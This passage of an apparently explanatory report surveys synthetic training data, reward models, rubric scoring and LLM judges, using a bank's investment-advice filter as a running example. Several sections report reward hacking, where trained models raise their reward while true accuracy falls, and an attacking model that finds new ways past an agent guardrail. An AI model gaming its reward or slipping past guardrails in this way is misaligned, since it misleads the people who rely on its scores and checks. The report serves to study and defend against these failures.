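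The grade depends on the amount of noise. With the data expanded fourfold, it was 1.96 at the best setting, 1.63 with too little noise and 1.51 with too much. Bad synthetic pairs can be worse than none: a cruder method, which drew embeddings from a simple bell curve, lowered the grade from 1.43 to 0.94 at eightfold expansion. The paper proves that a synthetic pair keeps most of the original's margin, up to an error that grows with the noise and with the autoencoder's mistakes. This guarantee is weakest for pairs that began with a small margin, including the near misses that matter to the bank.

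The bank's compliance staff could not inspect the new examples, because people can't read embeddings. The method also needs real pairs to start from. It still helped with only 100 of them (0.93 against 0.68), which a bank could label in a few days, but every new point lies near an old one. If none of the 100 pairs concerns pensions, the expanded dataset will hardly cover pensions either. Because another reward model did the grading, the gains show agreement with that model more directly than agreement with people.

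### Scoring against a rubric

A team can also avoid training a reward model and score each reply against explicit criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace this approach to Constitutional AI, whose principles were the same for every prompt. Newer systems write a separate rubric for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, and an LLM judge decides whether the reply meets each one. If $c_j$ is 1 for a criterion that the reply meets and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is its weight, the reward is

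$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls. The following invented rubric for the customer who wants to leave the fund uses the same weights.

| Criterion | Weight | Full reply with advice | Terse reply without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the exit fee | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
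| Explains that the holding may have lost value | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Links to the factsheet | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids telling the customer what to do | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The forbidden reply scores higher because a weighted sum lets thoroughness offset a violation, so the bank shouldn't rely on a weight to enforce a prohibition. It could set the reward to zero whenever a reply gives advice, and it would still want an output filter.

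Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, which worked better than the fixed sum. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, a model trained this way scored 35.9%, against 23.9% for one trained on a judge's plain score out of ten. Rubrics written by people did no better, at 34.8%. The synthetic rubrics drew on reference answers. Without those answers, the score fell to 32.0%, barely above the 31.7% for a model trained with a judge that only compared each reply with a reference answer. For the bank, having compliance staff spend an afternoon writing reference answers may help more than elaborate rubrics. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", also underperformed, because it missed what each prompt required.

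*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which combining checkable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has the judge compare two replies using criteria adapted to them, instead of scoring each reply in isolation.

### What an application does with the scores

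The most thorough way to use a reward model is to fine-tune the main model by reinforcement learning, which samples several replies to each prompt (16 in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments) and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A simpler variant fine-tunes the main model on only the best reply to each prompt. Tao and colleagues did this with 1,000 prompts, comparing their reward model with one trained on synthetic text. GPT-4 preferred the model fine-tuned on their reward model's choices 61% of the time.

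Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the main model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, though a reward model can still label the pairs. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, DPO on 80,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o raised a 7B model's score on a test of difficult instructions from 18.3 to 51.9. With labels from the 32B reward model instead, the score rose to 55.4, but the uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap.

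The bank could also leave the main model unchanged and use best-of-$n$ sampling. This is easy to reverse if the reward model turns out to be bad, but the bank pays for $n$ replies each time. A reward model that only compares two replies can still pick the best one through a knockout tournament, which takes $n-1$ comparisons. On three benchmarks with known answers, the 32B reasoning model chose a correct reply from 32 candidates 77.4% of the time on average, compared with 56.0% for GPT-4o.

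The remaining use is to hold back replies that score too low.

### Why a ranking score has no natural cut-off

Pairwise training doesn't set a threshold for blocking, and the Bradley-Terry formula makes it clear why. Write the score as $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and reply $y$, and add any amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt:

$$\big[r(x,A)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,B)+c(x)\big] = r(x,A)-r(x,B)$$

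Adding the same number to the scores of both replies in a pair doesn't change their difference or the loss. The training data therefore doesn't determine whether replies about exit fees should score around 2 or around 20. For example, two permitted replies to a question about fees might score 2.4 and 1.9, while two replies that give forbidden advice about when to sell score 4.0 and 3.1. A threshold of 3 would block the permitted replies and pass the forbidden ones, even if the reward model ranked each pair perfectly.

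In practice the offsets are not completely arbitrary, because one network scores every prompt and tends to give similar prompts similar offsets. But training never corrects them.

Sun and colleagues argue for comparing replies across different prompts, mainly because such pairs differ more in quality, which makes them easier to label. These comparisons would also fix the offsets relative to one another, putting a fee reply and a sale reply on one scale. The zero point of that scale would still be arbitrary. The score would still measure how good a reply is relative to others, and excellent but forbidden investment advice may rank above a clumsy permitted answer. If the bank labels replies as permitted or forbidden to set a threshold, it might as well train an output filter on those labels.

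Rubric scores have a natural range of 0 to 1, but they are no safer to use as a cut-off, as the two replies to the fund question showed. The bank could block any reply that fails a single criterion, "avoids telling the customer what to do", which would then work as an output filter that uses an LLM judge.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model can rank ordinary replies well and still go wrong when an application optimises against it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible replies. For the bank, suppose the first is clear, the second is vague, and the third is rare, misleading and full of regulatory language. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model weights acceptability at 60% and an irrelevant feature, on which the third reply scores highest, at 40%, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

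The main model produces each of the first two replies 49% of the time and the third 2%, so the reward model ranks correctly for 98% of the output. These are the results of best-of-$n$ sampling with those numbers.

| Candidates ($n$) | Average reward | Average true acceptability | Chance of the misleading reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 28% |
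| 64 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 73% |

Selecting from four candidates improves the bank's replies. With 64, the reward is highest, but the replies are worse than with no selection. This is over-optimisation, where the reward keeps rising after true quality has started to fall. A small random test set would probably not reveal it, since the misleading reply makes up only one in fifty ordinary outputs.

Best-of-$n$ limits how far the output can drift. Drift is usually measured by the KL divergence between the new and old distributions of replies, and Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites an upper limit of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 candidates. Fine-tuning has no such limit unless the developers impose one, and it can make a rare reply common. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that DPO also degrades in a similar way as the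 drift grows.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) documents an extreme case in legal reasoning, where the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between training steps 15 and 45 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. Of 320 questions, the model had answered 141 correctly before training but got them wrong by the end. It corrected only four earlier mistakes. Its answers also grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon.

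The study by Mahmoud and colleagues is more directly relevant to a team that uses a cheap LLM judge. They trained a 7B model on medical and scientific questions with rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. At regular intervals, they had three frontier models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Many of the false credits went to replies that met only half of a two-part criterion or only touched on the right topic.

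GPT-4o-mini also supplied Gunjal and colleagues' training rewards and graded their main HealthBench results, so those gains may be partly inflated. They are probably real in part, because HealthBench scores under the weak judge did improve at first in the newer study's medical runs, then lost a quarter of that gain between steps 200 and 450.

A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. In the strong-judge medical run, frontier models given the rubric favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while those without it favoured the original on 78.4%. Training had made the replies more complete but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for penalising errors or unwanted content. The researchers ran each configuration only once and did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would help.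 Still, a bank that writes rubrics should probably put more weight on what replies must leave out.

This is why a shared bias does more damage than random noise. If every synthetic label comes from a judge that scores long, reassuring replies higher, the reward model learns that preference and each step of fine-tuning increases it. Held-out labels from the same judge won't reveal the problem. In Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge runs, the training judge's reward was still at or near its peak at the final checkpoint, well after the panel's reward had begun to decline.

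More comparisons help less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Whichever is smaller sets the limit. If comparisons are the limit, going from 10,000 to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 22%. If the team raises $K$ well beyond $\ln M$, the extra drift brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely, but a 70B reward model both labelled the pairs and defined true quality. The labels had random noise in some runs and never a systematic bias, so this is close to a best case for synthetic data.

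Fresh comparisons can slow the decline. When Meta developed its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, each round of training changed the replies, and the reward model's accuracy could drop quickly on replies unlike those it was trained on. Meta therefore collected new human preferences on the latest model's replies before each new round. The survey of reward hacking finds that retraining on updated human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time. The bank could update its synthetic comparisons overnight by sampling new pairs of replies from its current chatbot and having the judge label them. That would keep the reward model's training data close to the chatbot's current replies, but if the judge favours reassuring replies, the new labels will too. Correcting that bias takes labels from people or from a judge that doesn't share it.

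## Controlled experiments on how the examples are made

The bank could add many optional steps to its data generation, such as having a second model check every label, training the generator to write requests that fool the filter, or making ten times as much data. A good score for the finished filter doesn't show which of these steps helped.

A controlled experiment changes one step and keeps the rest the same, as *Fence* does when it compares its full pipeline with data generated in a single pass. To find out whether checking labels is worthwhile, the bank would train one classifier on checked examples and an identical one on unchecked examples, then test both on the same requests, labelled by its compliance staff. The difference in accuracy would reflect both the effect of checking and chance. Generation and training both involve randomness, so the bank should ideally repeat the whole comparison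 several times. A small test adds more random error, and a classifier that is 85% accurate can easily score five points too high or too low on 200 requests.

### How BARRED writes and checks its examples

*BARRED* is by Arnon Mazza and Elad Levi of Plurai, a company that works on guardrails of this kind. Their method starts from a task description and, in their experiments, 10 to 30 unlabelled examples. GPT-5-mini does all the writing and checking.

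1. The model lists dimensions along which cases could vary. For each dimension, it lists possible values and gives each a probability, which encourages it to go beyond the most typical ones.
2. The software picks a dimension, a value and a label at random, with both labels equally likely.
3. The model writes a borderline case that fits all three, with a reason for the label.
4. An advocate defends the label and never changes its position, while two judges decide for themselves. The instructions for one judge favour recall, and those for the other favour precision. If the judges don't both accept the label, they read all the arguments and decide again.
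5. If they still don't both accept it, the model rewrites the case to meet their objections and a new debate begins. After a set number of failures, the software drops the case.

The process stops at 1,000 accepted examples per task.

One task has the policy "never disclose the GPS coordinate locations of individual employees". In one run, the software prompted the model for a permitted case in which the coordinates had no link to staff. The model instead wrote a chat in which the agent gives the names and coordinates of three technicians. Both judges rejected it twice. In the rewritten version, the agent refuses to locate the technicians and gives the coordinates of two service centres. Without the debate, a chat that clearly violated the policy would have entered the training data as a permitted example.

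Rewriting can also make a case too easy. In a task about health advice, the software specified a permitted answer that lists typical symptoms. The first draft described the symptoms of several kinds of conjunctivitis, and the judges disagreed about whether this was advice. The rewritten answer named the kinds but left out the symptoms, which were the borderline feature the software had specified. Mazza and Levi don't measure how often this happens.

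### Results on the four tasks

Mazza and Levi fine-tuned small models on the accepted examples. Besides the privacy and health advice tasks, the models checked whether a customer service agent handles repeated messages correctly and whether an AI agent's research plan follows its instructions. This is their accuracy on the human-labelled test sets.

| Model | Repetition (158 items) | Privacy (112) | Plans (164) | Health advice (200) |
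|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, not fine-tuned | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3B, fine-tuned | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 14B, fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The abstract's claim that small models fine-tuned on this data "consistently outperform" the best proprietary models is false for the Qwen models. GPT-5-mini matched or beat the 14B model on three of the four tasks, and GPT-4.1 tied with it on the fourth. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano did match or beat every other model, but its lead over GPT-5-mini on repetition and plans is only two or three test items.

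Fine-tuning produced a much clearer improvement, raising the 14B model from roughly chance to between 0.85 and 0.93. Since GPT-5-mini wrote and judged the training data, the results on the first three tasks look like a cheap model learning to copy an expensive one. That is still useful for a filter that has to check every request. On health advice, the fine-tuned models did better than GPT-5-mini itself, and it isn't clear why.

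The human-labelled test sets are partly artificial. The original benchmark had only 34 cases for repetition and 22 for privacy, so Mazza and Levi added more. For the plan test, a person inserted faults into 82 good plans. The paper also reports scores on synthetic test sets with human-checked labels. The fine-tuned 3B model scored 0.95 on the synthetic privacy and health tests, about 15 points higher than on the human-labelled ones. Since people checked the labels on both, most of that gap probably comes from differences in the text rather than in the labels.

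### Did the debate help?

To test the debate, Mazza and Levi trained one model on unchecked first drafts and another on drafts that a single model had critiqued and revised (self-refinement). Accuracy on human-labelled data was 0.85 with the debate, 0.58 with no check and 0.53 with self-refinement.

The paper does not identify the task or the model behind these numbers. With the debate, the model also scored 0.99 on synthetic data, and no fine-tuned model in the main results has that pair of scores. The closest is the 14B Qwen model on health advice, with 0.85 and 0.98. The result covers only one task, apparently from a single run. Still, a 27-point gap is far too large for a small test set to explain.

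The experiment shows that some form of checking and rewriting mattered a great deal, but it does not show that the debate itself did. It did not compare the debate with a simple vote by two judges, which would take less compute.

It's also odd that the model with no check scored only 0.58, which is close to guessing on a balanced test. In the plan task, a little under 70% of 1,350 debates ended in straightforward agreement with the intended label. Even if the other 30% or so of labels were all wrong, a classifier could normally still learn the rule, as long as the errors were random. So the unchecked labels were probably wrong much more often than that, or wrong in a consistent way. The technicians' coordinates suggest how the errors could be consistent, because a model that has to write a permitted case close to the line may cross it. If so, part of the debate's benefit comes from correcting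 errors caused by asking for borderline cases. The paper doesn't test easier examples without a debate.

Self-refinement didn't help. It scored five points lower than no check, a difference within the error of a test this size, and the two tied at 0.65 on synthetic data. Mazza and Levi think a model without an opponent tends to confirm its own first judgement. This adds to the doubts about self-checking in the pipeline of O'Neill and colleagues.

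Other automatic checks can fail too. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) cites an experiment on code models in which filtering the training data with tests written by a language model brought no improvement. The explanation given there, that a check can't be better than the model behind it, would also apply to investment advice, even though the two fields are very different.

### Training the generator to fool the classifier

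Ilin and colleagues at Apple started with seed data from public datasets and from human red-teamers, who wrote examples for each category of risk. They trained a 300-million-parameter classifier on this data and measured its loss on every example. They discarded the 20% with the highest loss as probable errors and, from the rest, kept the examples with above-average loss. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter generator on these hard examples, used it to write 10,000 new ones, and trained the classifier further on those.

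On ToxicChat, the classifier's F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.57, but the area under its precision-recall curve rose from 0.74 to 0.78. This suggests that the classifier had become better at ranking prompts but its threshold no longer suited its scores. F1 rose by two to four points on the other three test sets. However, one of those, HarmBench, has no safe prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect F1 on it.

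The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, using the classifier's loss as the generator's reward. F1 on ToxicChat was 0.57 after one round and 0.47 after two, by which point the area under the curve had dropped to 0.69. A flaw in the reward caused this. A good classifier has its highest loss on mislabeled examples, so the generator got the highest reward for writing unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and safe prompts when asked for unsafe ones. One of its "safe" prompts asked for a way to manipulate people. With less constrained forms of reinforcement learning, the generator collapsed into strings of repeated words and symbols.

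*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) describes a similar loop with better results. Its generator rewrites each of about two million public examples eight times, and the classifier retrains on the rewrites it got wrong. The generator then learns to prefer rewrites like these. The paper proves that an idealised version of this game converges to an equilibrium, but the proof assumes that every rewrite keeps the original's label, an assumption that failed at Apple.

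F1 rose most in Spanish and German. The original data were 81% English, while the first batch of synthetic data was 13% English, so the gains may come from the added non-English data and not from training the generator and classifier against each other. The paper's ablations don't separate these two effects.

### A loop with an independent check

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids wrong labels by using policies that a program can check. The guardrail, developed at Amazon Web Services' research lab, checks whether an AI agent's actions break rules such as "each transfer must not exceed $500". The experiments use synthetic environments, with no production systems or real user data. An attacking model writes requests meant to cause a violation, and another model proposes an action in response. The software carries out the action in a sandbox, and a rule-checking program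 decides whether it broke the policy. The training data excludes cases that the program can't decide.

The attacker draws on an archive of strategies, which stayed fixed at 18 in one run and grew to 25 in a matched run as the attacker found new ways past the guardrail. The guardrail can mark an action "verify" or "block". In the table, misses are the share of attacks that succeed, and false refusals are the share of harmless sessions with at least one blocked action.

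| Guardrail | Misses, "block" only | False refusals, "block" only | Misses, "verify" also blocks | False refusals, "verify" also blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 14.6% |
| Trained, fixed archive | 10.8% | 6.7% | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| Trained, growing archive | 8.2% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 12.5% |

Under the standard rule, the growing archive reduced misses by 2.6 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. But of the 15 extra attacks it stopped, the other guardrail marked 13 as "verify", and the advantage disappears when "verify" also blocks.

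Much of the benefit of training also disappears under the stricter rule, where training with the growing archive cut misses only from 3.2% to 3.0% and false refusals from 14.6% to 12.5%. The guardrail did get better at telling the two kinds of action apart, but a large part of the headline improvement comes from blocking what it used to flag. Comparing two classifiers at a single threshold can make a stricter classifier look more accurate.

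Shang and colleagues also trained a guardrail on the program's labels instead of a language model's. It missed more violations (11.4% against 8.2%) and made slightly fewer false refusals (6.5% against 7.5%). This is surprising because the language model was the more lenient labeller. In the released data, it labelled 180 of the program's 1,095 violations as compliant, but only 11 of the 1,941 compliant actions as violations. But each run generated its own examples, so the difference may have little to do with the labels. The researchers acknowledge this. They also used only one generation seed.

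### Quantity and selection

Adding more synthetic data did not consistently improve results. Ilin and colleagues added between 100,000 and a million synthetic prompts to public training data. On ToxicChat, F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.59 with 100,000 synthetic prompts, then fell to 0.55 with a million. On WildGuard, another public test, F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.78 with 100,000 and reached 0.86 with a million, but the area under the curve never returned to its original level.

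*SingGuard-NSFA* also gained almost nothing from nearly doubling its data on requests. Other experiments used far less data. Mazza and Levi used 1,000 examples per task, and the growing-archive run at Amazon used about 1,500 records over ten rounds, counting repeats. These results suggest that the bank should spend any further money on something other than more examples, though they don't prove that a thousand are enough.

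Selecting examples had a larger effect. Ilin and colleagues embedded each synthetic prompt and kept the ones most similar to a small set of real ToxicChat prompts. Training on the selected prompts gave an F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.55 for training on all one million. This is one of the largest effects in any of these experiments, but the real prompts came from the same dataset as the test, so part of the gain may be specific to ToxicChat. A team starting without user data has no such prompts, though customer emails might serve as a rough substitute.

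The same researchers tried to remove mislabeled examples from public training data. They added a loss term that moves examples into a separate cluster when the classifier can't fit them, then deleted that cluster. F1 rose on all four test sets, including by ten points on ToxicChat, but the area under the curve fell slightly on two of them. The cleaning may therefore have improved how well the scores fit the threshold more than how well the classifier ranks examples.

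### Diversity and the choice of generator

Mazza and Levi tested the effect of diversity by changing how many dimension values the software could draw from. Accuracy rose quickly over the first few values and more slowly after that. They repeated each setting five times with different random values, which makes this better evidence than their single comparison of label checks. The results support giving the generator varied instructions, but they don't show that the paper's way of finding the values is better than a list written by the bank's compliance staff.

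Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, kept the classifier and the permitted examples fixed and replaced only the violating ones. Some replacements came from ordinary prompting and others from activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state to push its output towards, say, flattery or toxic language. The researchers measured each classifier by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random violating example above a random permitted one.

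Only 41 of 136 steering set-ups beat prompting, and none did for toxic language. The best set-up beat prompting on the other three kinds of violation, but that compares the best of 28 attempts with a single prompted run.

Stronger steering made the violations more blatant but less coherent and usually less varied. For flattery and for answers that contradict their source, sets with more blatant violations tended to produce worse classifiers (correlations of −0.41 and −0.57). Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing data by a combined score for blatancy, coherence and diversity. Including diversity made the score predict classifier performance more consistently, but the correlations were modest. For contradictory answers, coherence alone was a better predictor (a correlation of 0.60, against at most 0.27 for the combined score). Because steering strength changed all three qualities together,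 the study can't show that diversity itself caused the better classifiers.

A larger generator didn't score better overall either. The 7B version of the model used for steering had a significantly higher combined score than the 32B version in 8 of 16 comparisons, and a lower one in 2. But the researchers trained classifiers only on the 7B model's text, so they didn't test whether the 32B model's text would have produced a worse classifier.

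Few teams choose a generator based on such tests. Practitioners in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) described picking whichever model was available and met their immediate needs. Mazza and Levi used one generator throughout, and Ant Group used 74. Both choices are reasonable, but neither has the kind of evidence that supports the label check.

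### What the bank should adopt

The bank should have separate judges check its labels and send failed cases back for rewriting. This step has the largest measured effect, though the evidence comes from one unnamed task at a company with an interest in the result. That experiment used the same model to generate and judge the examples, so it doesn't show whether a different model would judge better. Varying the instructions takes little effort and has decent evidence behind it. Training the generator against the filter in a loop is hard to recommend unless something independent of both can catch wrong labels, and a program can't do that here because it can't decide what counts as investment advice.

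The loss formula gives a good reason to use near-miss examples, and most of these pipelines do, but neither *BARRED* nor Shang and colleagues compared them with easier examples. For now, developers mostly choose the share of borderline cases in a training set by custom.

The bank could test that share itself. If compliance staff labelled a few hundred sentences from customer emails, the bank could train filters on different mixtures with a few hours of computing. It should set each filter's threshold to give the same rate of false refusals before comparing their misses, so that a filter doesn't look better just because it is stricter.

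## Comparisons with human judgement

The bank's experiments would treat its compliance staff's labels as correct. This is a sensible starting point, but two staff may label the same request differently, and both may depart from the policy they helped write. So if an LLM judge agrees with the staff on 85% of requests, the staff may have mislabelled some of the other 15%.

### Agreement and chance

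The simplest measure is the share of items on which two labellers agree. It can mislead when one label is rare, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will usually agree even if they notice completely different things. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

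In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of messages that an AI agent might send for a user, such as an email requesting a grant. Annotators marked whether each message leaked private information and whether it left out something the task needed. Their leak labels were more reliable than their omission labels, with a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.56 for leaks and 0.12 for omissions. Raw agreement was similar, at 78.4% for leaks and 75.8% for omissions, but only 16.5% of messages had an omission label, and two people who applied it at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time. Annotators hadn't seen the files and memories behind each message, so they mostly spotted an omission when the other message in the pair contained the missing fact.

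Neither measure shows whether a team's labels follow the written policy. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, gave four annotators a policy that lists piracy as a nonviolent crime. Three of the four still didn't flag "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?" A judge that agreed with the majority would therefore mislabel this request under the policy.

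### How people and models curated 40 million pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of dividing labelling between people and models. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs, over 99% of which contained model-written prompts or responses, and had people label only a small fraction.

For each pair in the first stage, an LLM wrote notes on the task type, how objective and how controversial the preference was, what a good response should contain, and how to choose between the two responses. Annotators used these notes to label a "gold" set. They could consult search engines and chatbots, and had to search when a label depended on facts, but they made the final decision themselves.

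The team then repeated this loop eight times:

1. Train a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs and test it on the gold set.
2. For each gold pair, retrieve similar pairs from the unverified pool. The software retrieves up to eight if the reward model chose the wrong response, but only one if it chose the right response with 90% confidence.
3. Ask several LLMs to label the retrieved pairs, with up to eight similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt. Each model votes more than once, and the software combines the votes across models.

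This stage produced about a million pairs. The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions and involved no people. Two reward models, one trained only on human-verified pairs, checked the existing labels. LLMs then relabelled pairs whose labels conflicted with the better first-stage model's predictions. This left about 26 million pairs.

Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months, at $0.10 to $0.70 per label. That comes to around 100,000 labels for less than $100,000.

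The team trained eight reward models on the result. The best, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. A version that also used the discarded pairs, with their labels reversed, reached 88.6%. Many of these benchmarks have machine-made labels, but the standard 8B model also agreed with human labels 81.2% of the time on an internal test, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

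The LLMs that labelled the data averaged 86.0% accuracy when they voted as a panel. The panel did better than the standard 8B model on questions with a checkable answer and slightly worse on most tests of subjective preference. A team that trains the small model therefore gets roughly the panel's accuracy without running a dozen large models for every comparison.

### What the agreement figures mean

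Liu and colleagues also relabelled their gold set in four ways and measured how often each method reproduced the original human labels.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without LLM tools | 81% | 76% |
| LLMs with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| LLMs with human curation and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

Few people would dispute the labels on the objective pairs, which mostly cover factual questions, mathematics and code. Labels on the subjective pairs may depend on taste or values.

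The people who made the gold labels had search engines and chatbots, so the second row of the table compares people without tools to people with them. The combined methods look better partly because they resemble the process that produced the gold labels, so the table does not establish that they are more accurate than people. The method in the last row has a further advantage because its retrieved examples normally come from the same gold set.

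Training a reward model on the labels is a fairer test. In one experiment, a starting model averaged 71.0 on the benchmarks. Adding data that people had checked without notes or tools raised the score by 0.4. The gain was 1.1 when the checkers had the LLM's notes, and 3.2 when they had the full set of tools and rules. The three batches of data could differ by up to 0.6 before anyone checked them, so the 0.4 gain may be noise. In a related experiment, filtering by LLMs alone raised the score by 0.1.

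Neither people alone nor LLMs alone improved the data much. Over all eight rounds, data filtered with human guidance gave a score of 79.0, compared with 74.2 for data filtered by LLMs and a reward model and 72.2 for unfiltered data. The LLMs included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to test fully automatic filtering at scale with the newest reasoning models, so the gap might be smaller today.

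### Preferences from people and from machines

Concern about this gap predates the Skywork models. In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) compared five kinds of human and machine data, including preferences. They argued that the two match only superficially, and that models trained on machine data can perform worse as a result. In one example, the question was whether people in Korea under Japanese rule watched much *Iron Chef*, a programme that began in 1993. People preferred the reply that said no, while a GPT model preferred one claiming that Koreans had watched a Korean version.

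Current judges would rarely make that mistake, but the source of the labels still matters. Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on each of nearly 40 public datasets. The model trained on 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' replies, predicted human votes with 69.4% accuracy, the highest of any dataset. The model trained on UltraFeedback, a popular machine-labelled dataset, reached 64.4%. However, the UltraFeedback model did better on average across all seven benchmarks, scoring 68.8% against 61.7% for the model trained on human votes.

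Each source of labels seems to do best on tests that resemble it. But the test of human votes also came from Chatbot Arena, so the advantage on that test may reflect the website's visitors and questions more than people in general.

Neither dataset would suit the bank on its own. Visitors to Chatbot Arena would probably vote for the reply that tells them what to do with their money.

### Does consistency bring correctness?

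Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, wanted the written policy to determine each label, regardless of who applied it. Published safety policies often define a category in a sentence or two, but Berlin and Swanda's harassment policy runs to over 300 lines, with a decision procedure, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. Under this policy, a labeller should flag a conversation only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour. Each policy produces two labels, one for what the user is trying to do and one for whether harmful material appears anywhere in the conversation.

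One method for finding gaps in a policy is to have models from different companies label the same conversations. When the models disagree, an AI agent traces the disagreement to a section of the policy and drafts an amendment, and a person decides whether to accept it.

The policies were tested on 392 prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Three people and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) read the same documents. This is how often each trio was not unanimous about the user's intent, per 1,000 prompts.

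| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Nonviolent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

Out of 392 prompts, the difference is about two for harassment and about four for hate speech. Only nonviolent crime shows a clear gap, with about 118 split decisions against 33. The paper mentions 100 cases similar to the film question, so most of this gap might come from a single disagreement over whether piracy counts as crime, which a short meeting with the annotators could have resolved.

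The long policies also made models agree more often on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 24.1 of every 1,000 conversations with a one-paragraph definition, and in 1.0 with the full policy. Some of that improvement may come from flagging less, because models that flag few conversations can disagree on only a few. Labellers following the full policy should flag only unambiguous cases, and as few as 16 sampled conversations counted as harassment under it.

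A judge also has to be capable enough to use a document this long. GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Opus much more often than the larger models did, and in 93% of those disagreements it flagged something that Opus did not. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which OpenAI built to read policies, mostly matched the large models despite being much smaller.

The evidence on correctness is much more limited. On HarmBench, the first harassment policy gave an F1 of 0.47 and missed 65% of violations. A later version raised F1 to 0.65 but still missed 48%. The paper doesn't clearly state which reference labels define a miss.

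All four annotators had labelled 23 of the first policy's 26 misses as harassment, and many were requests to invent defamatory stories about politicians. The policy explicitly excluded political criticism, so the model was probably applying it as written. The policy itself needed to change, which more agreement between models would have hidden.

A lone annotator can be right to disagree with the others. After a single annotator flagged a request for an article claiming that historians had inflated the death toll of the Armenian Genocide, Berlin and Swanda found that their hate speech policy didn't address genocide denial. A majority vote would have discarded the only label that indicated this gap.

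Human annotators also made systematic mistakes. Berlin and Swanda reviewed all 91 cases where the human and model majorities differed on intent. Annotators often filed a prompt under one category when several applied, and they flagged alarming words without checking for the required elements. But the reviewers had written the policy, and because they looked only at disagreements, they would have missed mistakes that people and models shared.

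### Giving a judge human explanations

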